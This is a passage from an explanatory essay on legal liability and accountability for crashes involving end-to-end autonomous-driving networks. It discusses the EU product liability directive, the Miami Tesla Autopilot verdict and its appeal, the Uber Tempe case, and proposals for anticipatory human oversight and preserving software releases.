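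Two of the directive's rules matter especially for fused networks. If a maker refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. In the cyclist crash, the maker would thus share the burden of the network's opacity. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a fault counts as undiscoverable if a few million more simulated miles would have revealed it.

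### The Benavides verdict

The best-known American verdict also depended on the system as a whole. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a dropped phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. This version of Autopilot predated Tesla's end-to-end network.

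In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a bystander's death in a crash involving a Model S on Autopilot. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site Electrek. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and had not warned them properly. A jury could decide both points without identifying which part of the software had failed.

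Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, and argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation. If the court based that limit on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $172 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

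McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road because of a phone. Prosecutors in the Tempe case decided that the company had committed no crime, while jurors in Miami made a different company pay a third of the compensatory damages, plus punitive damages. Much of the difference comes from the kind of proceeding. A criminal court has to convict or acquit a defendant, but a civil jury can divide damages by percentage, and the shares have to add up to 100 percent even if moral responsibility doesn't divide that way.

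### What payment leaves open

Rules that make someone liable for the whole vehicle can close most of the financial gap. Under German law, the keeper's insurer would compensate the injured cyclist without anyone having to establish how the network works. Some losses may still go uncompensated, for instance if a maker has gone bankrupt or successfully argues that a defect was undiscoverable.

Payment doesn't give the cyclist an explanation. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate matter that their account of answerability does not settle. Uber's case shows that compensation doesn't settle answerability either, because the company reached a settlement long before the public learned how its software had treated Herzberg. That information came from the NTSB, which had access to the logs and a duty to publish its findings.

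Anticipatory oversight allows people to give an explanation even when nobody can interpret the network. Before a system acts, people set out its purposes, limits and priorities, along with the conditions under which it must turn to a human, and they then revise these in light of what it does. Researchers at a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar in Germany had already proposed such advance limits for systems that act too fast or too independently for real-time supervision. After a harm, people can compare the record of these decisions with what the role required. The carmaker could not tell the cyclist why the network pulled out, but it could say what gap it had considered safe, how often the car had broken that limit in tests and why it released the car anyway. For Baum and colleagues, the cyclist has a right to an answer whether or not a technical explanation exists.

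This would close much of the accountability gap if the record is honest and has some influence on how the car drives. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that companies could produce such documents for show. They also require that people can revise the system's priorities without fully retraining it. A fused car meets this requirement for a speed cap or a rule about when to call a remote agent, but usually not for how patiently it follows cyclists. Baum and colleagues think high-risk AI agents should not be deployed until they meet these requirements. A serious objection to applying this to cars is that if a fused car injures fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until its makers can adjust it more easily would lead to more injuries.

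Blame is a separate matter, and sometimes no one should be blamed. If the maker took every reasonable precaution, the lack of a culprit is not a flaw in the law, and blaming someone anyway would only create another crumple zone. If a company has been reckless, civil courts can assign blame through punitive damages, as the Miami jury did. The jurors based that judgment on how Tesla had designed, limited and described its system, which they could assess without interpreting the network.

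Legislators could make it easier to establish responsibility after a crash by requiring makers to preserve every software release, with its test results and an inventory of its training data. Investigators could then replay the crash years later. A maker that retrains its network every month may have replaced the release involved in a crash several times before the case reaches court. Germany requires vehicle keepers to record the software version, but the version number is of little use if the maker has deleted the parameters.
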